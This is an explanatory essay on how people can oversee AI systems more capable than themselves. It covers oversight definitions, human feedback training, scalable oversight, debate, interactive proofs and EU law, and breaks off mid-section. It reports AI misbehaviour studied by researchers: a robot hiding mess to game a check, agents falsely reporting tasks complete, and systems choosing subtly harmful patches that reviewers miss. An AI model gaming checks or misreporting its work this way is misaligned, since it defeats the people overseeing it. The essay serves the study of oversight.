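# What People Need in Order to Oversee AI Systems More Capable Than Themselves

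## What does it mean to oversee a system more capable than you are?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce harm. A radiologist oversees AI when she reads a brain scan that software has already marked for bleeding and corrects the report where the software is wrong. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, and AI companies use human judgements to shape how their models behave.

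These arrangements make the most sense when people can do the work better than the machine. AI systems now outperform most people at many tasks and all people at some, so overseers increasingly have to judge work they could not have done themselves.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of oversight that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

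Oversight under this definition is deliberate and has to be assigned, so a customer who happens to notice a chatbot's mistake is not an overseer. Its success is measured by reduced harm, which means a person who signs off on every output without ever preventing harm is not overseeing effectively. Gaube and colleagues warn that a badly designed arrangement can give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it. An overseer needs enough understanding to see when to act and enough control to do so.

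### Three jobs under one name

People oversee AI at different stages of a system's life, and someone who is good at overseeing one stage may be poor at another.

During training, people rate a system's outputs, and developers use the ratings to change how the system behaves. Any single rating has little effect, but a mistake that many raters share can end up in everything the system later produces.

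During use, people approve, correct or stop individual actions. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight, and it is the radiologist's job. She has one case in front of her, often little time, and a patient who will bear the consequences.

Auditing a system over time is slower and relies on different evidence. An auditor looks through records from days or weeks of operation for patterns that no single case would reveal, such as a gradual loss of accuracy or a higher error rate for one group of patients. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a hospital where a clinical safety officer tracks the trend in false alarms and a governance committee can restrict the software to certain kinds of patient. They call the developers' part of this work systemic oversight, which can lead to retraining or redesign, and separate it from the work of compliance officers, who enforce laws and contracts.

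Their definition concerns systems in use, so it only marginally covers rating outputs during training. Rating still belongs with the other two jobs, because it helps determine the behaviour that every later overseer has to deal with.

### How human feedback training works

The standard way of turning ratings into behaviour is human feedback training, known technically as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that it could teach complex behaviour to simulated robots and to programs playing Atari video games. Their method had three parts, which ran side by side:

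- The system acted, and a person watched two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one.
- A second model, the reward model, learned to predict the person's choices by giving each clip a score.
- The system adjusted its behaviour to earn higher scores from the reward model.

If the reward model gives two clips total scores of R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made.

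Training a system on people's comparisons of its attempts takes people little time. Contractors needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The method also lets people teach what they cannot demonstrate, since most people can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip, even though hardly anyone could control the robot's joints to perform one.

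Training therefore depends on the raters' ability to recognise good work. Christiano and colleagues allowed for carelessness by assuming that people choose at random 10% of the time. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but errors that raters share do not. If most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the reward model will learn to score confidence highly, and training will produce more of it. CeSIA's textbook chapter *Oversight* states that people can give useful feedback only while they can still evaluate the outputs. A backflip is easy to judge, but a summary of medical research is harder, because a rater who has not read the research may have little to go on except how the summary sounds.

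### More capable at what?

A system is more capable than its overseer when it does the task better than the overseer can. The comparison holds only for that task, because the same system can be far better than a person at one task and worse at another.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) begins with what AI had achieved by late 2026: gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Very few people could have produced any of these. Yet leading models still sometimes failed when asked to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count the ones with no steam rising from them.

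Kelly and colleagues at Google built a test from 544 questions of this elementary kind. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrongly while they were writing the test, and only groups in which at least three out of four people had solved the original question. They then asked 18 models every question six times.

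On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Their estimated chance of answering all four questions in a group correctly four times in a row, which takes 16 right answers, averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half came from questions that it got right on only some tries. An overseer who tests a system once can easily miss the second kind of fault.

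Individual human answers to the original questions that made it into the final test were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' single-try scores. The two figures are not strictly comparable. People answered only the original questions, once each and without tools, and the researchers had picked the questions partly because models failed them and people did not.

The pattern of errors is more useful for oversight than the totals. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Counting objects was among the hardest categories for the models and among the easiest for people. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Across 19 question categories, human and model accuracy were negatively correlated (−0.64).

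This is mildly encouraging, because a person and a system that fail at different tasks can in principle catch each other's mistakes. To do that, the person has to know which kind of task they are facing, and the test suggests this may not be easy. Among the 12 best models, failing one question only weakly predicted failing its close variants, so an overseer cannot simply learn a list of topics on which to distrust the system.

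### From control rooms to AI judges

Concern about people supervising capable machines is older than modern AI. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators with the hardest parts of a job while taking away the practice that prepares them for it. Gaube and colleagues place her work in a long line of research on aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. Overseers in those settings often had a fixed standard, such as the safe range on a pressure gauge, but no such standard exists for good advice.

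The AI version of the problem took shape in 2016, at first as a shortage of time for checking an AI's work. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) asked how to train a robot to clean an office when nobody has time to inspect the results thoroughly. Ideally, the robot would aim for a result that would satisfy a user who had examined it for a few hours. In practice, its trainers would rely on signals that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy that signal by hiding the mess. Amodei and colleagues called the problem of training an AI with so little checking "scalable oversight". In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced the paper, Olah (2016) described scalable oversight and the paper's four other problems as minor issues for the time being.

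In that picture, the user would judge the robot correctly if she had enough time. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the paper, described a harder case in an interview with Davey (2016), in *Supervising AI Growth*. An amateur chess player can understand a stronger player's move by studying it for long enough. But Christiano expected that researchers would eventually have to deal with systems that surpass people "at basically everything", and evaluators could then no longer trust their own judgement. He proposed having AI systems do most of the evaluating. People would use one system to help supervise a somewhat more capable one, then use that one to help supervise the next. He also recognized that the human role shrinks at every step, until one machine is in effect evaluating another, and that the machines may drift away from what people value.

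Finding out whether the people at the start of such a chain are up to the job requires studying people, and in 2019 hardly anyone in AI safety was trained to do that. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) called on psychologists, economists and others to study human judges directly. They listed reasons why a person might give the wrong answer to a question about what an AI system should do. The person may be biased or lack specialist knowledge, the question may take more working out than anyone can manage, or the right answer may depend on the customs of a community the person doesn't know well.

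They were especially worried about answers that sound plausible but are wrong in ways that are hard to spot. A system can give such answers without intending to deceive. If it has learned only from human approval, it may have no standard of truth apart from what people approve of.

Irving and Askell proposed to begin with people playing the part of the AI systems. They were particularly interested in debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a less expert judge. They suspected, though only as an intuition, that debate would help judges above some threshold of ability and mislead those below it. If they were right, whether debate helps depends on which side of the threshold real judges fall. In announcing their paper, they added that OpenAI was starting this research and hiring social scientists to do it.

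### Testing oversight before it is needed

By 2022, the meaning of scalable oversight had shifted from the resources needed to check a system's work to the checker's ability to do so. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. The term now also commonly refers to proposed methods, most of which use AI assistance, that are meant to keep human supervision reliable as systems grow more capable.

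Such methods are hard to test because people can't tell whether the supervision worked unless they can tell whether the system's answer is right. Bowman and colleagues used a workaround called "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people then try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts mark the result at the end.

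The first experiment was a simplified version that used answer keys in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams or about a story of roughly 5,000 words, for which they had five minutes. They could question a chat model that was often wrong.

| Average accuracy | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
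| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model beat both the model alone and their own unaided scores, although the model was unreliable and nobody had told them when to believe it. The study was small, with four participants counted for each task. Bowman and colleagues also showed participants the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer would not have. The participants were overconfident too. When their combined vote on an exam question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time. Some had accepted the model's confident false claims because they knew too little about the subject to object.

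Researchers still use the design. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the supervisors know little about programming and describe the software they want in ordinary language. A model writes it, and experts who took no part in the process evaluate the result.

Sandwiching needs experts who are better than the model, and fewer tasks have such experts as systems overtake them in one field after another. Researchers then have to assume that a method that worked when experts could check the results will keep working when they can't. Practice also lags behind the research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there was still no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols of this kind in production.

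That leaves three questions about the people who do this work. What capacities does a person need to oversee a more capable system? Which of those have researchers found lacking when they tested people? And which of the missing ones can training, institutions or other AI systems build or replace?

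## What must an overseer be able to do?

To prevent a harm reliably, a person needs some action that would avert it. She also has to know that the harm is coming and which action to take, be able to take it, and want to. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) builds on this observation to define an overseer as effective if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

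### The four conditions

An overseer has causal power when she can change what the system does or what follows from it. Formally, this is "the power to establish a sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world. How much power she needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while staff using software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking. A broken stop button and a procedure in which nobody acts on the overseer's objections are both what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, because they give her no causal power.

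Overseers have epistemic access when they have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation". They have to understand what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how they could intervene and what each intervention would lead to. Recognising some risks also requires knowledge of social or cultural norms. Overseers' knowledge can have gaps, as long as they know enough to reduce the risk. Even an expert may lack epistemic access if she has only a few seconds to respond to a warning, because she cannot find out in time what it is about.

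Self-control is the overseer's ability to choose any course of action open to her and follow through. Drugs, a seizure or severe lack of sleep can take it away, and so can the job itself. Sterz and colleagues give the example of supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders. The problem is the design of the work, and a more conscientious employee would only partly make up for it.

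The last condition, "intentions that are fitting for their role", requires the overseer to want to reduce risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A racist who oversees an admissions system fails this condition if he overrides the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly. Ordinary conflicts of interest can have a similar effect. If a hiring manager must invite only the best candidates and also check her software for unfairness, the second task may require her to invite candidates who look weaker on paper.

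Sometimes the person hands the work back to a machine. In the opinion piece *AI’s human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) relays a news report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Their grades lacked the human judgement that OpenAI was paying for.

On a common philosophical account, a person is morally responsible for an outcome if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. Sterz and colleagues therefore summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. On this account, an overseer who could not have known about a harm, or could not have stopped it, was not morally responsible for it, and her employer cannot make her morally responsible by writing that into her job description. Legal responsibility may follow different rules.

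In their definition, Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is "sufficient". Effectiveness comes in degrees, and an overseer counts as effective if she is effective enough for the setting. A hospital could therefore accept all four conditions and still not know whether its own arrangements meet them.

### Why competence is not a fifth condition

Sterz and colleagues leave competence off their list of conditions because it overlaps so heavily with the others. Being competent at a task roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it. A competent overseer is more likely to gain and keep epistemic access and self-control, and to use her causal power well. Without the necessary competence, she is unlikely to be effective, if she can be effective at all.

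Under the four conditions, a person can oversee a system more capable than she is, because she doesn't have to match it at its own task. The hospital's safety officer, for example, can track false alarms without being able to read a brain scan. If oversight required her to match the system, overseeing a more capable one would be impossible by definition.

The definition also makes a difficulty easy to overlook. Sterz and colleagues list 16 factors that help or hinder oversight, from stop buttons to exhaustion, and mark which conditions each one usually affects. Fourteen affect epistemic access, eight affect fitting intentions, seven affect self-control and five affect causal power. Expertise in the system's task is only one of the 14, so others, such as explanations of the system's outputs or software that picks out the cases worth reviewing, might make up for a lack of it. But an explanation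 helps only someone who can follow it. As with the robot's backflip, the overseer needs to be able to judge the result even if she can't perform the task herself, and the definition doesn't guarantee that this is possible.

Gaube and colleagues build on the four conditions and list skill separately. They divide an overseer's capability to intervene into authority, skill, willingness, situation awareness (a correct understanding of what is going on) and coordination with other overseers. Self-control is not on this list, although they treat attention as part of monitoring. Coordination is the main addition, since the four conditions describe one person at a time. When they worked through the case of a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that neither would take responsibility.

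Gaube and colleagues also ask whether an intervention is feasible. An overseer may have every personal quality on the list and still have no workable option, because stopping the system takes too long, costs too much or creates a danger of its own. Sterz and colleagues treat cost slightly differently. They consider a button that halts an entire production line an unattractive but real option, so a worker who can press it has causal power. Gaube and colleagues treat the cost as making the intervention less feasible. Their test is more useful to an employer, because a button does little to reduce risk if nobody dares to press it.

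### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act turns parts of this into legal duties. It divides them between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. As the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

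- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule has exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

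Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in the role.

Causal power and epistemic access are both recognisable in Article 14. Sterz and colleagues point out that fitting intentions have little direct equivalent there, because the law is concerned with what people do. They also note that Article 14 covers the system's output but does not mention its input, which can be just as important to understand.

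When a system is more capable than its overseer, the overseer may interpret an output correctly and still be unable to tell whether it is right. A doctor may understand that the software gives a patient an 80% chance of bleeding in the brain, but have no way to tell whether 80% is accurate. The provider's duty to support interpretation does not solve this problem, so oversight depends heavily on the competence that Article 26 requires.

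Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, set new dates:

| Systems | Articles 14 and 26 apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk because of their use, for example in education or the courts | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk because they are products, or safety components of products, under listed EU product laws | 2 August 2028 |

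Most high-risk systems on the market by then will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amendment also softened a general training duty. Companies previously had to ensure that staff working with AI were sufficiently literate in it, and now must only take measures to support that literacy.

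One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards, which would give companies a recognised way to comply. According to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published one standard, on quality management.

Many overseers will remain outside these rules even after 2028. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how the Act treats AI agents, systems that pursue a goal by taking many actions with little supervision. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but they are not necessarily high-risk. The paper also concludes that the Act's approach to oversight suits agents poorly, because companies build them to work largely without people.

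### One security patch

In a hypothetical case, an AI agent finds a flaw in a payment company's login system and writes a patch, a small code change to fix it. An engineer has to approve the patch before it goes live. The patch fixes the flaw, but it also makes the system accept login sessions that should have expired.

The engineer has causal power if her refusal keeps the patch out, but not if the patch goes live automatically when she has not answered within an hour. Refusing is unsafe because it leaves the original flaw open, so she may need a further option, such as switching off the affected feature until someone corrects the patch.

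For epistemic access, the reviewer has to notice the change to session expiry and understand why it matters, even though the agent's summary may describe only the flaw it fixed. Self-control means reviewing the fortieth patch of the day as carefully as the first. Her intention to review carefully is harder to maintain if her manager judges her by how quickly she clears the queue, since every careful review then counts against her.

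If the agent gets better, the overseer's epistemic access is likely to fail first, because the obvious mistakes disappear and the remaining ones are harder to spot. She also becomes less motivated to check, since if 999 patches in 1,000 are sound, a day of careful checking will usually turn up nothing. Sterz and colleagues note that it is rational to pay less attention to a reliable system, and that a long run without bad consequences can produce "learned carelessness". They suggest that this can be seen as a loss of self-control or as a change in the overseer's intentions. A more accurate agent can therefore weaken three of the four conditions even when everyone acts reasonably.

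Speed reduces what she can find out before she has to decide. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, every minute she spends on review gives them more time to do damage. In the extreme case, speed also removes her causal power, because the chance to block a change passes before a person can react.

At 20 minutes per patch, the engineer can review 24 patches in an eight-hour day. Twenty agents that each write three patches an hour produce 480 in that time, which leaves her one minute for each. The company could hire 19 more engineers, but then no single reviewer would see how the patches interact. Gaube and colleagues accept that this kind of real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made up of many interacting agents.

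The engineer keeps her formal power to refuse through all of this, except at very high speeds. An inspector would find a qualified person with the authority to say no and a complete record of her decisions, but would find it much harder to establish whether she had understood what she approved.

### Must the overseer know what the system knows?

In his writing on informed oversight, Paul Christiano set a demanding standard for that understanding, requiring the overseer to know everything the system knows. A system "knows" something in this sense if the information affects what it does.

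Christiano's reasoning starts from human feedback training. Suppose an agent has two ways of closing the login flaw and has learned from its own test runs that one of them leaves old sessions open. The engineer sees only that both patches close the flaw and that the unsafe one runs faster. She prefers the faster patch, and training on her choices makes the agent more likely to write others like it. If the agent didn't know about the old sessions either, it might still write a harmful patch by accident, but it couldn't use that information to choose the harmful patch over the safe one. The danger he had in mind comes from the difference between what the system can take into account and what its overseer can.

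He expected that a person would need to work with AI assistants to meet this standard. This arrangement was much like the chain of AI evaluators he had proposed in 2016.

Sterz and colleagues require only that an overseer know enough to reduce the risk. This seems more reasonable, since the engineer does not need most of what the agent has processed. But she may not be able to tell which parts matter until she has seen them. A summary written by the agent does not solve this problem, because it may omit a fact she needs.

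She could instead refuse any patch she does not understand. That protects her from hidden defects, but it also means rejecting good patches and leaving known flaws unfixed. This approach works better where waiting does little harm than it does in security.

The company can also manage with less knowledge by limiting the damage. It could release each patch to 1% of its servers first and withdraw it if something goes wrong, so that the engineer only needs to recognise trouble once it appears. This is a sensible precaution against crashes, but it gives little protection if the patch quietly exposes customers' card numbers, because withdrawing the patch does not recover them. The company can therefore relax Christiano's standard of full informed oversight when harm is visible and reversible, but much less easily when it is hidden or permanent.

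### Setting the terms in advance

An overseer can also do much of her work before the system acts. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that agents make this necessary, because approving each action defeats the purpose of using an agent, and looking for patterns afterwards can come too late to prevent harm.

Their example is an agent that manages a professor's correspondence and handles dozens of items an hour. There is a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already full. But over a week, most of the refusals go to students, whose requests tend to arrive at short notice. The professor cares about mentoring and would object to the pattern, but no single refusal would have alerted her to it.

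Baum and colleagues propose that the overseer write down a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. It has four kinds of content, which the security patch can illustrate:

- purposes, such as closing exploitable flaws without changing who can log in;
- limits on what the agent may do, such as a ban on altering session rules;
- considerations for cases the rules do not settle, such as a preference for small changes that are easy to undo; and
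- triggers for handing a decision to a person, such as a patch that affects access to customer data.

The agent works within these terms. Afterwards the overseer reads through what it did, looks for patterns, and revises the agenda for the next cycle. She still intervenes during the work, but mainly in response to a trigger. A manager delegates to an experienced employee in a similar way, but the employee has learned many unwritten expectations through training and conversation. The overseer has to make far more of these expectations explicit for an agent.

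This changes what the engineer needs to know. She spends less time on individual patches and more on deciding what matters and where the dangers are. She may be able to judge these well even if the agent writes better code than she does. Self-control also becomes easier because she no longer has to stay alert through hundreds of approvals.

She still needs knowledge of the system, though. A trigger works only if the agent, or some other software, recognises that a patch affects customer data. If the agent misjudges this, the engineer never sees the case. She also has to understand the agent's work well enough to compare it with her agenda afterwards. Baum and colleagues say the technology must let her express reasons and exceptions as well as rigid rules, check the agent's record against them, and make revisions that reliably take effect. They acknowledge that companies could produce agendas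 and inspection records that change nothing.

They also take a stricter view of responsibility than the formula of Sterz and colleagues suggests, although the two teams overlap. Under the formula, an overseer is not morally responsible for a harm she could not have known about. Baum and colleagues hold that she still owes the people affected an answer if her role required her to guard against that type of harm, because she could have taken precautions beforehand. She can owe an answer without deserving blame. The professor may be able to show that her agenda was reasonable, or that nobody could have expected her to foresee the gap, but a student who lost supervision is entitled to hear that explanation from her.

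Baum and colleagues' proposal is philosophical, and they did not test it on overseers. They cite discouraging evidence about current agents. In one study, researchers tried to make agents misbehave and recorded 11 kinds of failure, including false reports that a task was complete. An overseer who relied on those reports would be comparing her agenda with a false record. Baum and colleagues conclude that if the technology cannot yet support this kind of oversight, companies should put off using high-risk agents until it can.

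## Can people check work they could not have produced?

People can easily check some work that they could not have done themselves. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm within a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. The difference in difficulty grows with the size of the number. No known method lets an ordinary computer factorise the product of two primes with several hundred digits each in a practical amount of time, but a phone can multiply the two primes almost instantly.

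Computer scientists call the problems that a computer can solve quickly P, and the problems whose answers it can check quickly NP. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) applies this distinction to human supervision. Tasks that people can demonstrate correspond to P, and tasks where they can only recognise success, like the robot's backflip, correspond to NP.

A factorisation is easy to check because the answer contains all the evidence the checker needs, but many answers don't. Irving and colleagues give the example of someone who asks where to go on holiday and gets the answer "Alaska". However closely she looks at Alaska, she won't learn whether somewhere else would be better.

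### Questioning a stronger party

Sometimes the checker can get the missing evidence by asking questions. Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a friend tells her that one is red and the other green. She shows him one in each hand, puts them behind her back and decides at random whether to swap them. Then she shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. He can answer correctly every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same. Ten correct answers in a row would therefore give her strong evidence that the colours differ, because his chance of guessing right that many times is 1 in 1,024.

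Computer scientists call this kind of procedure an interactive proof. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a much weaker verifier asks questions before deciding whether to accept it. The procedure must allow an honest prover to convince the verifier of a true claim, and must give any prover, however clever, at most a small chance of convincing the verifier of a false one.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a 1992 theorem that a fast verifier can check the answer to any problem in the class PSPACE by questioning a sufficiently powerful prover. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving it takes exponentially long.

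But these methods need a mathematically precise definition of a correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider an AI system that drafts contracts. People decide what a contract means, a misplaced comma can cost a company millions, and paying experts to read every draft in full would be far too expensive. A procedure for checking such work has to rely on human judgement, even though people cannot write down the rules behind that judgement. The main theorems about interactive proofs are false under that restriction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recover much of the benefit by making two provers compete.

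### Debate before a human judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a competition in which two AI systems take turns making short statements and a judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their holiday example, Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge has to follow only this line of argument, rather than compare every possible destination.

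Their example of counting prime numbers shows why this can work. Suppose Alice says there are 78,498 primes below one million. The judge can't count them, but she can test whether a single number is prime. Alice has to divide her total into 41,538 primes in the lower half of the range and 36,960 in the upper half, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to the total. If the total is false, at least one of these figures must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 20 divisions they are arguing over one number, and the judge settles the dispute by testing it.

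Let H be the judge's yes-or-no verdict on a question q. If the judge checks only one proposed answer x, the test is whether some x exists for which H(q, x) is yes. If an opponent can reply once, the test is whether some x exists for which H(q, x, y) is yes for every possible reply y. Irving and colleagues proved that if the debaters play perfectly and have enough turns, a fast judge can reach the right answer to any question in PSPACE.

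This carries over to people only if it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treated as a question for experiments. In the experiment they ran, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two programs with opposing answers chose the pixels.

The 2018 theorem also assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob can catch a false count of primes only if he knows the true one, and in harder cases an honest debater might need an impossibly long time to find the right answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed debates that an honest system can win with a manageable amount of computing, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. One system writes out its reasoning, the other points to a step it considers wrong, and a person judges that step. The person makes the same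 number of judgements however long the reasoning is.

Later work has further reduced what checking requires. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge needs to consult very little of what the debaters say, because doubling the size of the problem adds only a fixed amount to the most she has to read. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) provides procedures that use a single prover, with no competitor, for some computations that depend on outside judgements.

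These savings depend on strong assumptions about people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that a person could judge the full reasoning correctly, given enough time and care. Debate saves that person time, but it doesn't give them an understanding they could never have reached. The proofs also treat human judgements as the standard of correctness, so a prejudice that most judges share counts as correct.

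Irving and colleagues had their own doubts about the judges. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind. They also imagined a dispute over a lemma on page 1,729 of a proof in a field the judge has never studied. She could still follow an inference of the form "there is only one of these and only one of those, so there is only one of the combination", but they doubted that people are good at this without knowing what the words mean. They left that question for researchers to test with human judges.

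### When the checker makes mistakes

The colour-blind woman could also lose track of whether she had swapped the balls. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) adds this kind of mistake to the theory. Its verifier is a person who questions a language model about a fixed claim and may make a mistake in any of her checks.

Two rates determine how well she is protected against false claims. The first, s, is the highest probability that a false claim passes a correctly performed check. The second, e, is the highest probability that she performs the check incorrectly. In the worst case every botched check counts as a pass, so a false claim is caught only when she does the check properly and the check exposes the fault. The chance that it passes a round is therefore at most

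b = 1 − (1 − e)(1 − s).

The reviewer starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by b each time a check passes. She rejects the claim as soon as any check fails and accepts it once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest risk she will tolerate of accepting a false claim. Zhang and colleagues proved that the probability that she ever accepts a false claim is at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything she has asked.

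A second theorem gives a minimum probability that she accepts a true claim, provided the score can reach the threshold in K rounds. That minimum is the chance that the model answers adequately times the chance that she checks correctly, multiplied across all K rounds. Both theorems hold even if the rounds are not independent, as long as the limits on the error rates hold in every round regardless of what happened in earlier ones.

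Suppose the rounds are independent, s is 0.5, e is 0.1, and the model always answers true claims adequately. A false claim then has at most a 0.55 chance of passing each round, and at most a 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.25%, chance of passing all ten. But the reviewer gets through ten checks without a mistake only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. If every mistake makes a sound answer look faulty, she wrongly rejects a true claim 65% of the time.

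| Ten checks, s = 0.5 | False claim accepted, at most | True claim rejected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer errs on 10% of checks | 0.25% | 65% |
| Same reviewer, repeating each failed check once | 0.56% | 10% |
| Reviewer errs on 1% of checks | 0.11% | 10% |

Under this rule, human error therefore affects verdicts on true claims much more than verdicts on false ones. An overseer who rejects two sound answers in three will soon face pressure to stop checking. Repeating a failed check before rejecting an answer is an easy remedy, but it works this well only if errors in the two attempts are independent. A reviewer who has misunderstood the question will probably misunderstand it again.

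The value of s depends on the task. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an organiser checking a conference schedule for clashes. She checks one randomly chosen requirement at a time, such as whether a speaker has to be in two rooms at once. If only one of 200 requirements fails, a single random check misses the clash 99.5% of the time, even if she makes no mistakes. She would need 598 random checks to bring the risk of missing it below 5%, so she would do better to go through all 200 requirements. Random checks save work only when a false claim would fail many of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention a way of rewriting mathematical proofs so that a verifier learns something useful from three randomly chosen bits, but human reviewers normally have to check work in the form they receive it.

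Splitting up a review can help when the whole is too much to check reliably. In another example, the reviewer has to check a matrix product, in which two grids of numbers combine into a third. She could redo the whole multiplication, or she could multiply both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes far less arithmetic and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues assumed that she would redo the full multiplication correctly 93.8% of the time, which leaves a 6.2% risk of accepting a wrong product. Five of the smaller checks, with the same total effort, reduced that risk to 3.3% and still accepted a correct product at least 91% of the time.

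These error rates are assumptions, and the comparison is sensitive to them. When Zhang and colleagues halved the assumed mental load of redoing the full product, that method met their targets too. Language models filled both roles in all their simulations, so nobody yet knows what e is for a real person reviewing a real argument.

### Three results in mathematics

Mathematics is the field where people most often check AI work they had failed to produce themselves. Three results from 2026 differ in how much the checkers had to understand.

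The Jacobian conjecture concerned maps that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using polynomials, which are formulas built from addition and multiplication. The conjecture was that any such map that is reversible near every point is also reversible overall. In July 2026 mathematicians using Anthropic's AI system Claude Fable found a map of three variables for which this is false. Terence Tao gave the formulas in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. They can be checked with a short calculation. It confirms that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant always equals −2, which makes the map reversible near every point. It also confirms that three different points all land on (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map cannot be reversed overall.

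Finding the map was much harder. Tao calculated that, for a typical map of this kind, 1,299 unwanted coefficients would have to vanish at once, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that other people had posted independent verifications on the day of the announcement. Tao later tried to explain in a post why the formulas work, but he still had no fully satisfying geometric reason for one step.

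The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took more expertise to check. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026 by constructing sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs for some fixed ε above zero. Nobody could confirm this by drawing the points and counting. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives an explicit version in which ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

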